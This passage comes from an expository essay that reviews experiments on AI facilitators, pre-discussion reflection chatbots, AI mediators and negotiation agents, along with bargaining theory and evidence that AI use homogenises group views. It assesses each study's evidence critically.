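Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about 2.5 more of the 30 available facts than groups led by a human volunteer, and 2.9 more than groups with no facilitator. GPT-4o addressed members by name in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the humans. So live facilitation can draw in quiet members, at least when the prompt makes that a priority and each member has something specific to add.

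However, the decisions did not improve, and the differences in the bottom two rows of the table could be due to chance. In 63 percent of the GPT-4o groups, the facts in the chat pointed to the best city, but only 23 percent chose it. People seem to have kept giving extra weight to the city they first favoured. The facilitator may also have taken some of the attention they needed. It posted at least every 90 seconds, its messages averaged 79 words compared with nine for the humans, and participants found it more distracting.

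Tessler and colleagues cite an older study, from 2023, of Stanford University's online deliberation platform, in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. Given the charity experiment, ratings like these are weak evidence that a discussion went better.

A newer trial did find better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three did a hidden-profile task about hiring. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) unanimously chose the best candidate. When GPT-5 facilitated by writing to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (57 percent), and the same number did when it wrote privately to each member. GPT-5 did not know which candidate was best.

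This facilitator was more selective than the GPT-4o one. After each participant's message, GPT-5 scored how much three possible interventions would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an objection to an agreement that seemed to be forming too quickly. It sent the highest-scoring one only if its score was above 70 out of 100. The objections may have mattered most, because they target the problem Alsobay and colleagues encountered, where a group has the facts but sticks with its early favourite.

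But the task was also easier. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so the group had no shared wrong answer to give up. The scoring may also have contributed to the gain, since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, so some of the gain could come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one for the best candidate. The trial is fairly good evidence that a facilitator can raise agreement when agreement is hard to reach, but weaker evidence that people reasoned better. It included no human facilitator.

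A bot can also supply arguments instead of managing the conversation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which a bot added missing arguments to ten-minute discussions about AI in healthcare. This widened the range of arguments discussed, even when participants knew the bot was an AI. Such a bot is useful if a group has overlooked something, but whoever writes or trains it can influence the result more directly than someone who only controls the summaries.

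AI facilitators could probably say less and still help groups about as much. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model studied recorded conversations and wrote its own rules for facilitating. The team then used those rules in 462 live conversations, including open discussions, negotiations and attempts to agree on a charity. Groups got about as much done as earlier groups whose facilitator followed carefully hand-written prompts, while the facilitator sent 25 percent fewer messages and used 29 percent fewer words. Participants also reported less friction, but the two sets of groups were recruited separately, not randomly assigned, so that difference could have other causes.

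### Preparing people before they talk

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, kept AI out of the discussion. They recruited 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

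Everyone read a short factual introduction, then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing their thoughts in response to fixed questions, or watching an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

The chatbot was non-directive, with instructions not to persuade, teach, praise or criticise. It helped people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. The written questions addressed the same points. In one conversation about Medicaid, a participant supported work requirements on principle. When the chatbot asked how they would work in practice, the participant admitted having no idea. A few messages later, the participant noticed that the policy could be circular, because people need to be healthy to work.

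The team measured discussion quality with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues designed in 2003 to code political debates. It scores each relevant message on seven scales.

| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said | Responds to it or builds on it |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
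| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good or to helping the worst off |
| Respect for affected groups | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | Sticks to a position | Proposes a compromise on the issue |

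A message's score is the sum of the seven, and a group's score is the average over its messages. "I'm against it" scores low, while a message scores high if it acknowledges the benefits of facial recognition, explains why they don't justify scanning everybody, and suggests searches with a warrant instead. The index measures how people argue, so a polite, well-organised argument from false premises can score very high.

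Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher than those who had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those who had written alone (d = 0.27). d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50 percent if the chatbot had no effect. The gain over the video was 0.23 points per message, equivalent to about one message in four moving up one step on one of the seven scales. A reader comparing two transcripts would probably not notice the difference, but it is a respectable gain for seven minutes with a chatbot. Writing alone made no detectable difference.

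The benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38). Groups that began on the same side showed almost no gain, but 88 such groups were too few to rule out a similar benefit.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, was both the chatbot and the judge that scored the discussions. This is a problem because people might pick up phrases or habits from the chatbot that the same model then scores highly, even if a human reader would see no improvement.

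Li and colleagues checked Gemma's scores in two ways. They rescored every message with a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models' scores for the groups correlated at 0.88. They also had three people score each message in a sample of 108. On the messages that both the human raters and Gemma marked as relevant, their scores correlated at 0.70 overall, but the correlations on individual scales ranged from 0.05 for respect for affected groups to 0.74 for level of justification.

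The checks show that Gemma's scores are meaningful, but they do not rule out a bias in favour of the chatbot groups. A correlation of 0.88 leaves about 23 percent of the variation in one model's scores unexplained by the other's, while an effect of d = 0.31 accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation between groups. Both models also come from Google and may share biases. It would be more convincing if people scored whole discussions from each condition without knowing which groups had used the chatbot.

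Two other findings make it more likely that the effect is real. The clearest gain over writing alone was in the level of justification, the scale on which Gemma and the human raters agreed best. Also, before the discussion began, people who had used the chatbot said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions did. This difference was small (d of about 0.17) and no longer statistically significant by the end of the discussion, but it doesn't depend on Gemma's judgement.

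The chatbot also does not seem to have pushed opinions in its own direction. By the end of the discussion, opinions had shifted by about the same amount in all three conditions, with no difference in direction. The chatbot did make people reconsider earlier, as 30 percent of those who used it changed their rating of the policy during the seven minutes, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote and 17 percent of those who watched the video.

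### Why preparation looked better

No experiment has compared preparation and live facilitation on the same task, so it is too early to conclude that preparation works better. The two DeepMind experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

Parisi and colleagues measured whether people chose the same numbers, while Li and colleagues measured how well people argued, and either can improve without the other. Parisi and colleagues also counted words such as "because" and "therefore" in people's messages, which allows a rough comparison. These words were about equally common with and without a facilitator. This suggests that live facilitation did not improve the arguments much either, though a word count would miss most of what the Discourse Quality Index measures.

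The groups also differed in how much they disagreed. Li and colleagues put supporters and opponents together where they could, and saw the clearest benefit in those mixed groups. The charity groups mostly agreed by the end without any help. Time probably mattered too, since five minutes is barely enough for three people to state their preferences, and reading a facilitator's messages uses up some of that time. With the chatbot, each person spent seven minutes chatting before a discussion that was twice as long.

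My best guess is that the most important difference is who does the reasoning. A live facilitator often summarises and compares ideas for the group, and people can just reply "sounds good". The reflection chatbot mostly asked questions, so people arrived with arguments they had worked out themselves. The success of the GPT-5 hiring facilitator fits this explanation reasonably well, because its objections and nudges left the reasoning to the group. But writing alone also made people do their own reasoning, and it didn't help, so the questions probably have to respond to what the person has just said.

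Rivals in AI development could each prepare privately with their own chatbot, without having to agree on a shared system or trust it with confidential information. But in the experiment every member of a group had the same preparation, so the effect of only one side preparing is unknown. The hidden-profile trials also avoided the honesty problem that limits the Habermas Machine, because the whole group succeeded or failed together and sharing a fact could only help. A nudge to contribute won't persuade a rival who benefits from withholding information.

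## Helping parties reach a better deal or settle a dispute

Negotiators often have a good reason to withhold information. A buyer who admits to being in a hurry invites the seller to hold out for more money. As Yang and Nyarko explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), both sides share the gains from openness, but only the side that discloses information risks being exploited. So both keep quiet and end up with a worse deal than they could have had.

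People also miss good trades when nobody is hiding anything, because they tend to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A 1996 review of 32 studies, which Yang and Nyarko cite, found that in about one in five agreements, both sides wanted the same outcome on some issue but didn't get it. When the two sides care about different things, finding the best combination of terms takes a deliberate search that many negotiators find too complicated.

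### A trade worked out in points

Suppose a customer wants a refund from an online shop and has posted a bad review of it. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much each matters to them. The customer puts 80 on the refund and 20 on keeping the review up. The shop puts 30 on keeping the money and 70 on removing the review. The obvious compromise is half the money back and a milder review.

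| Outcome | Customer | Shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half refund, milder review | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Full refund, review removed | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Full refund, review stays | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, review removed | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Moving from the halfway compromise to a full refund with the review removed is a Pareto improvement, and it raises the joint gains by half. But if the shop's owner admits that the money hardly matters, the customer might demand a full refund and leave the review up. A mediator that had heard from both sides in private could propose the trade without revealing what either had said.

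The extra 50 points exist only because the two sides have different priorities. If both put 80 points on the refund and 20 on the review, every outcome adds up to 100 and no trade can raise the total. Two AI companies could easily have priorities that allow a trade, for instance if one cared most about how long a pause lasts and the other about keeping inspectors away from its code. But if each mainly wants to be ahead of the other, there is no trade to find, just as when both sides put 80 points on the refund.

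### What hidden information costs even with a perfect mediator

Economists have known since the 1980s that a trusted mediator can't fully solve the problem of hidden information. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the likely range for the other person. An ideal bargaining procedure would have four properties:

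- Telling the truth is each party's best strategy, as long as the other does the same.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.
- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure has all four properties if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible. This includes procedures run by an AI. A coordinator could reproduce the result of any haggling by privately asking each person for their value and then playing that person's strategy for them, so a proof about coordinators covers every kind of haggling.

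The theorem doesn't apply if everybody knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the item is always worth at least $60 to the buyer and never more than $40 to the seller, they can trade at $50 without revealing anything. Bargaining can fail when either side might really be better off walking away, because then people who want the deal can pretend that they don't.

In the standard example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v can each be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability. If they traded whenever v was higher than c, the average gain would be 1/6. Now suppose they split the difference. Each names a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, each side shades its price in a straight line:

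ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48. They fail to trade, even though a sale would have created a gain of 0.2. Setting the bid equal to the ask shows that they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A gap of size g has probability density 1 − g, so the average gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which equals 9/64.

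That is about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, in this example, no voluntary procedure without outside money does better. The parties get most of the value even though 44 percent of the worthwhile sales fall through, because those sales have the least to gain.

An outsider would have to add a subsidy of 1/6, equal to the average gain from the trade, to recover the last 16 percent. Honesty is the best strategy for both parties only if each receives the whole gain, but the trade produces that gain only once, so the outsider has to supply the same amount again.

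Other ranges of values can be less favourable. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. So a good mediator can still help a lot, even when the parties have private information.

Who runs the mediator also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides and wants to maximise profit. In the standard example, this broker allows a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 1/2 more than the seller does. This halves the total possible gain, and the broker takes half of what remains, so the buyer and seller together get a quarter of the possible gain.

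The proof assumes that nobody can check what the parties report. A mediator that could verify some of their claims, as confidential AI inspectors might, would face a looser limit.

### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed to it

In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed post-settlement settlement, a way to make it safer for negotiating parties to be honest. The parties negotiate and reach a deal. A neutral third party then talks to each of them privately and proposes a replacement, but the original deal stands unless both accept.

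Information loses much of its bargaining value once the main terms are fixed, so parties can reveal more after they agree. A buyer with an urgent deadline can hide it until both sides agree on the price and then disclose it, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2020 procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, saying so before the auction could lower the price they received. Only 42 percent of bidders recommended it before the auction, but 94 percent of the winners recommended it afterwards.

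The second stage is still a negotiation, so each side can exaggerate how much a change would hurt it. Each side can veto any deal it considers worse than the first, but this doesn't guarantee that they find the best one. Raiffa's method also needs a first deal to start from, so it can't recover any of the 44 percent of worthwhile sales that fall through in the standard example. Rival AI developers have endorsed slowing down in principle, but they have no detailed agreement for a mediator to improve.

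Yang and Nyarko tested the method on 344 people recruited online, who worked in pairs and role-played the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In the control group, the deal each pair negotiated was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 privately interviewed each person for three minutes about what they wanted. The model had seen the deal and the chat, but not either person's confidential instructions. A second GPT-4.1 agent then read both interviews and wrote a new deal.

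Of the 75 pairs who received a proposal, 65 (87 percent) adopted it. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People with access to the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also thought the agreement was fairer.

The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer and who would cover the fees. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any terms besides the price, and most of those just restated the price or who owned the domain.

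Older software had much less success. In a 2016 study of 163 pairs who had reached an inefficient deal on Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, only 52 pairs entered the post-settlement stage and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of all the pairs. Inspire based its suggestions on preferences that people entered before negotiating and couldn't revise afterwards. To improve their deal, they also had to reopen talks with the other side. Users of a similar system from the 1990s complained that this brought back the uncomfortable part of bargaining. With Yang and Nyarko's system, people only had to answer some questions and then say yes or no.

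### What acceptance and satisfaction measure

The two success rates, 87 percent and about 13 percent, are not directly comparable. Inspire scored each deal against the users' stated preferences, so its 21 improvements were judged by a measure fixed in advance. Yang and Nyarko had no such scores, and infer from both parties' acceptance that the AI routinely found Pareto improvements.

These participants had several reasons to accept the new deal besides thinking it was better, so their acceptance is weaker evidence of improvement than it would normally be. Nobody had to transfer a real domain, so they could promise to do it by Friday without having to follow through. They knew that their bonus, up to $3, depended on the whole agreement "including price and other terms", and they may have thought a longer contract would earn them more. The instructions had also described the AI's role as finding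 win-win improvements.

Yang and Nyarko also acknowledge that part of the 0.74 difference in satisfaction could come from three minutes of friendly attention, because the control group had no conversation after the deal. The added terms might well have been useful in a real sale, where people do argue about fees and deadlines. But participants with the AI didn't find their agreement any clearer or easier to carry out than the control group did, though both groups' ratings were above 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

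A stronger test would assign points to every term, as in the refund example, and check whether both parties' totals went up. Until someone runs that test, the experiment is good evidence that people will let an AI rewrite a low-stakes deal, but only modest evidence about how much they gain.

### Calming a dispute

A dispute starts with a grievance, and angry people sometimes turn down trades that would benefit them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied an argument between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund and thinks the seller sent the wrong jersey, but the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they can also argue about apologies.

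In one conversation with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The buyer agreed but wouldn't apologise. The seller, who had seemed close to a deal, then decided not to negotiate with "customers like this", and the buyer walked away.

Hale and Gratch put 164 people in the seller's role. GPT-4o always played the buyer, partly because the team wanted disputes that needed mediation. An AI mediator was assigned to 55 sellers and a human novice recruited online to 50, while 59 had no mediator. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to step in from one to ten after each new message, and the full GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the rating was above seven.

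After the AI mediator wrote to the sellers, the average intensity of anger, fear and sadness in their messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't change significantly after messages from human mediators. Without a mediator, it stayed about the same before and after the points when the AI would have stepped in.

GPT-4.1 scored these emotions. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), so the finding is mainly about anger. The AI buyer may also have contributed to the result. A language model probably follows a mediator's suggestion more readily than a furious customer would, and sellers may have calmed down because the buyer did.

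The evidence on joint gains is weaker. To measure how much room for trade each dispute offered, Hale and Gratch compared how the two sides had divided 100 points among the issues. Their measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of points, which is 0 when the priorities are identical and about 0.39 in the refund example above. The AI mediator seemed to have a larger advantage over the human ones when priorities differed more, but this was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). Walkouts ended 47 percent of disputes with the AI, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human, but differences of that size could easily be chance.

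The AI did at least try to find trades, suggesting one at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the humans. Its suggestions were also far more concrete. One AI message offered two complete packages covering the refund, shipping costs and reviews, while a typical human message told the parties they would both have to compromise. A trained mediator would do better than these humans did, so the comparison shows what AI could add where people would otherwise have an amateur mediator or none.

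Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, so neither had to do the hardest part, which is persuading people to reveal what they want.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A neutral mediator needs the trust of both sides. If the parties can't agree on one, each could use its own assistant, which has less information about the other side than a mediator would but works only for its user.

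*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use such an assistant. An adviser suggests a move, and the user accepts or changes it. A coach comments on a move the user has drafted. A delegate moves on the user's behalf, and the user cannot veto the move. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to each player. Every group played three games, one with each kind of assistant, and members decided each turn whether to use it. All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

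Forty-four percent of participants said they would want the adviser in future, 19 percent the delegate, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent no assistant. But only the delegate seemed to raise joint gains. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had realised about 54 percent of the available gains. Access to the delegate added about eight percentage points, the coach about three and the adviser less than one. The delegate's effect was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after the team corrected for testing three assistants (p = 0.10).

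Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. Adviser users changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Coach users changed their own offers after only about 30 percent of its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96 percent of the time. People seem to like small, even trades, which feel fair but leave gains unrealised. Time pressure may have contributed, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took about ten seconds to reply.

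This explanation is incomplete. Accepted trades that began with the adviser were worth almost as much as those that began with the delegate (3.20 and 3.29 in joint gains per trade). Trades that people proposed by themselves differed more, at 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved the market for everyone. Players who never used the delegate for an offer earned about 22 percent more than players in the earlier experiment without AI, but that difference wasn't significant after correction either. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the players who chose to make their own offers may have been better bargainers.

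The delegate may not have a real advantage, but users almost certainly do prefer to keep control. A chief executive or head of state would presumably feel this preference even more strongly, with much more to lose and a board or the public to answer to. This makes post-settlement settlement attractive, because users can veto the whole package but can't scale back individual terms, so they keep control without editing out the gains.

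### When one side has the better assistant

Assistants that work for one side create a new kind of inequality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and then the agents bargained without human involvement. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

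The company also secretly ran parallel versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference.

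People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is another reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof of a good deal.

Other studies also find that capability matters in bargaining. In the consumer sales simulated in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts and found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost them money in 16 to 22 percent of cases, while the most capable models never did. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but it tested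 only four small models, all now outdated. In its simulated house sale, two of the four typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, while people settled around $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits.

A better bargainer mostly changes who gets what. If a seller gets a higher price for a bike, the buyer loses the same amount. If the weaker side expects this and refuses to deal, both sides lose what they would have gained from a deal. The effect could be worse between AI developers, because if the developer with the stronger model gets better terms, every negotiation adds to the incentive to have one. A shared mediator would avoid this incentive, but the rivals would have to agree on whose model to use.

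### How far this is from bargaining between enemies

Participants in these experiments played for small sums, and none of them was dealing with an enemy. Most were strangers recruited online, and the Anthropic employees were trading with their own colleagues. In the web-domain study, participants were told that they were not competing with their partner and that both could earn the full bonus. In the role-plays and the chip game, deals took effect automatically, so participants did not have to wonder whether the other side would keep its word, which would be one of AI developers' main concerns.

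Post-settlement settlement also works less well between rivals, because they will bargain again. It makes honesty safer because a secret is worth little after the deal, but only if the deal ends the relationship. The buyer of a web domain can admit to a deadline and never see the seller again. But if an AI company told a mediator after one agreement that it could have accepted a pause twice as long, and the mediator's new proposal hinted at this, its competitors would remember it in the next round. States that bargain under the threat of war have the same reason to hide their weaknesses.

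Enemies may also judge a deal by how their gains compare with the other side's. In the refund example, the trade gives the customer 80 points and the shop 70, and both prefer it to 50 each. But if the shop cared mainly about not finishing behind the customer, it would choose 50 each, even with full information and sound reasoning.

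## Testing whether decisions have improved or views have only narrowed

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their estimates are 80, 100 and 120, which average to the true value. After talking to a mediator, they all agree on 90, which is 10 too low.

In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, groups of five looked for the best host city. In 254 of the 281 groups, every member reported the same group decision, but only about a quarter of the groups had chosen the best city. If the researchers had measured only agreement, the trial would have looked very successful, with or without AI.

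Confidence isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges followed a debate and then discussed it with each other. They were right 63 percent of the time before the discussion and 62 percent afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 percent.

### What to measure instead

| Measure | How to score it | Main weakness |
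|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the decision with a known answer, or with what happens later | Most political choices have no known answer |
| Use of private information | Count how many facts that only one member held came up in the discussion | A group can hear a fact and ignore it |
| Joint gains | Add up the points that each party gave to the terms in advance | Parties may misstate their priorities |
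| Treatment of minorities | Compare how outvoted members and the majority rate the result | People may get used to losing and stop objecting |
| Durability | Ask people again months later, or check whether the parties kept the deal | It takes a long time, and bad decisions can last too |

Accuracy is the most convincing of these measures, but it often doesn't apply. The charity experiment had no correct answer, because people were dividing money according to their own values. In an agreement on the pace of AI, testers could measure accuracy on factual matters such as how far ahead one company is. But the right length for a pause also depends on how people weigh delayed cures against the risk of an accident, so testers would have to rely more on joint gains and durability.

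The evidence is thinnest on durability. Most trials of mediators and facilitators ended on the day they began, so it is unclear whether people still support their group's decision a year later.

The treatment of minority views can look different depending on what a tester examines. For example, a tester who read only the Habermas Machine's revised statements would have missed that members' own positions drifted towards the majority.

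### Experiments on group accuracy

Few experiments have measured whether AI support makes groups more accurate. In the two largest hidden-profile trials, GPT-5 helped groups find the best option (Córdova and colleagues), but GPT-4o made no detectable difference (Alsobay and colleagues).

In the city task, the best city scored 6 and the tempting wrong city scored 2 if a group counted every positive fact as plus one and every negative fact as minus one. But each member's own facts gave the wrong city 3 points and the best city only 1 or 2. Alsobay and colleagues estimated how strongly the groups' choices followed the facts they had discussed. A one-point change in the wrong city's score was associated with the choice 86 percent more strongly than a one-point change in the best city's score. Sharing more facts in the chat could not fully correct this imbalance.

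In the hiring task, each candidate had ten attributes, six of which only one member could see. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six for the best candidate. Groups with a shared GPT-5 facilitator mentioned 2.3. When GPT-5 wrote to each member privately, groups mentioned 1.9, an increase that chance could explain. Yet both versions raised the success rate by the same amount, so better sharing of facts probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

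Both versions also produced nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing on a candidate, so the unanimity rule is more likely to account for part of the gain. Counting the groups in which at least two of the three members chose the best candidate would help distinguish better judgement from easier agreement.

GPT-5 sometimes played devil's advocate, but it also wrote summaries and nudges, so the trial can't show how much its objections contributed. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier AI devil's advocate that improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions. An AI may suit this role because people often argue half-heartedly when they have to defend a view they don't hold.

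A devil's advocate may also make a discussion more pleasant without changing its result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior's role came with a different preference from the seniors', and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. When an AI raised counterarguments every eight messages, juniors rated overall satisfaction at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. But across the whole experiment, the groups' final choices matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors' preference may have been the better one.

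There is better evidence that AI can help individuals. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts, even when its instructions made it overconfident. But a group's forecasts can get worse even when its members' individual forecasts improve.

### When members improve and the group gets worse

The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised in a 2007 book, explains how this can happen. For any set of estimates:

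(average estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − average of (each estimate − average estimate)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates.

| Estimates | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 120 | 267 | 267 | 0 |
| 90, 90, 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

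The mediator in this example made the members more accurate on average, since two of them moved closer to 100. But it also removed all diversity from their estimates, so their errors no longer cancelled out.

The proof starts with each person's error, which equals the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the average's own error. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone gives the two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the differences from the group's average add up to zero.

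The theorem doesn't mean that more disagreement is always better. If the person who said 120 had said 150, diversity would have more than tripled, but that person's own error would have increased by even more, and the average would have moved from 100 to 110. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, makes a related distinction between weakly correlated errors, which benefit crowds, and estimates that are merely spread out.

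The cost of correlated errors is surprisingly large. Suppose n people make unbiased estimates, each with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their average is then

σ × √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

With 100 people and a standard deviation of 10, the typical error of the average is 1.0 if their errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.3, it is

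10 × √( (1 + 99 × 0.3) / 100 ) ≈ 5.5.

The 100 people are then only about as useful as three independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because even a million would have an error of about 5.5.

But human errors were never fully independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1, the error of the average is already 3.3. If everyone's use of AI raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, the error would increase by about two thirds. That is serious, but much less than the fivefold increase for a crowd whose errors were fully independent to begin with.

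Reaching a consensus can also improve accuracy if many groups do it separately. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), language models estimated how many plastic discs were in a jar. The average of 12 estimates that small groups had agreed on was much more accurate than the average of 36 individual estimates. Earlier studies found the same pattern in people.

This supports the Habermas Machine designers' proposal to divide a thousand participants among a hundred virtual tables. Each table could correct some of its members' mistakes, and the remaining mistakes could partly cancel out across tables. But if the same AI mediated at every table and had a consistent bias, the tables' errors would be correlated too.

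### How homogenization happens

People's ideas can become more alike simply because many of them ask the same few models for help, even if no model pushes them towards a particular view. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar ones to different users. Each person sees only their own conversation, so they have no reason to notice the similarity.

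Models also tend to favour typical answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They asked each model for 50 answers to each of 100 requests. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, even at settings that let the models vary their wording a lot. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of the model Qwen wrote exactly the same one.

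Training probably contributes to this. Developers train models on human ratings, and Jiang and colleagues argue that current methods tend to assume a single standard of quality. They collected 25 ratings for each of many answers and found that models predicted the ratings less well when the raters' tastes differed. A mediator that relies on predicted preferences could therefore misjudge the members with the most unusual views.

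Summaries can narrow the range further. Suppose 100 people comment on a proposed pause in AI development and a mediator writes a ten-sentence summary. If each concern got space in proportion to its support, one that four people raised would get less than half a sentence, so the mediator would probably leave it out. Other people would then be unlikely to think about it in the next round. Rare views are often wrong, but sometimes they contain a fact that everyone else is missing, as in hidden-profile tasks.

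### Evidence that views narrow

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers could get story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories were more similar to each other than stories by people writing alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but writers collectively produce a narrower range of stories.

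Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether one culture's habits displace another's. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

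The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. Most of the movement was towards American writing. A simple classifier identified the writer's country 91 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 84 percent when they wrote with it. For the emails, which mentioned no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, not far above chance. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the AI reduced mistakes by a similar amount in both countries.

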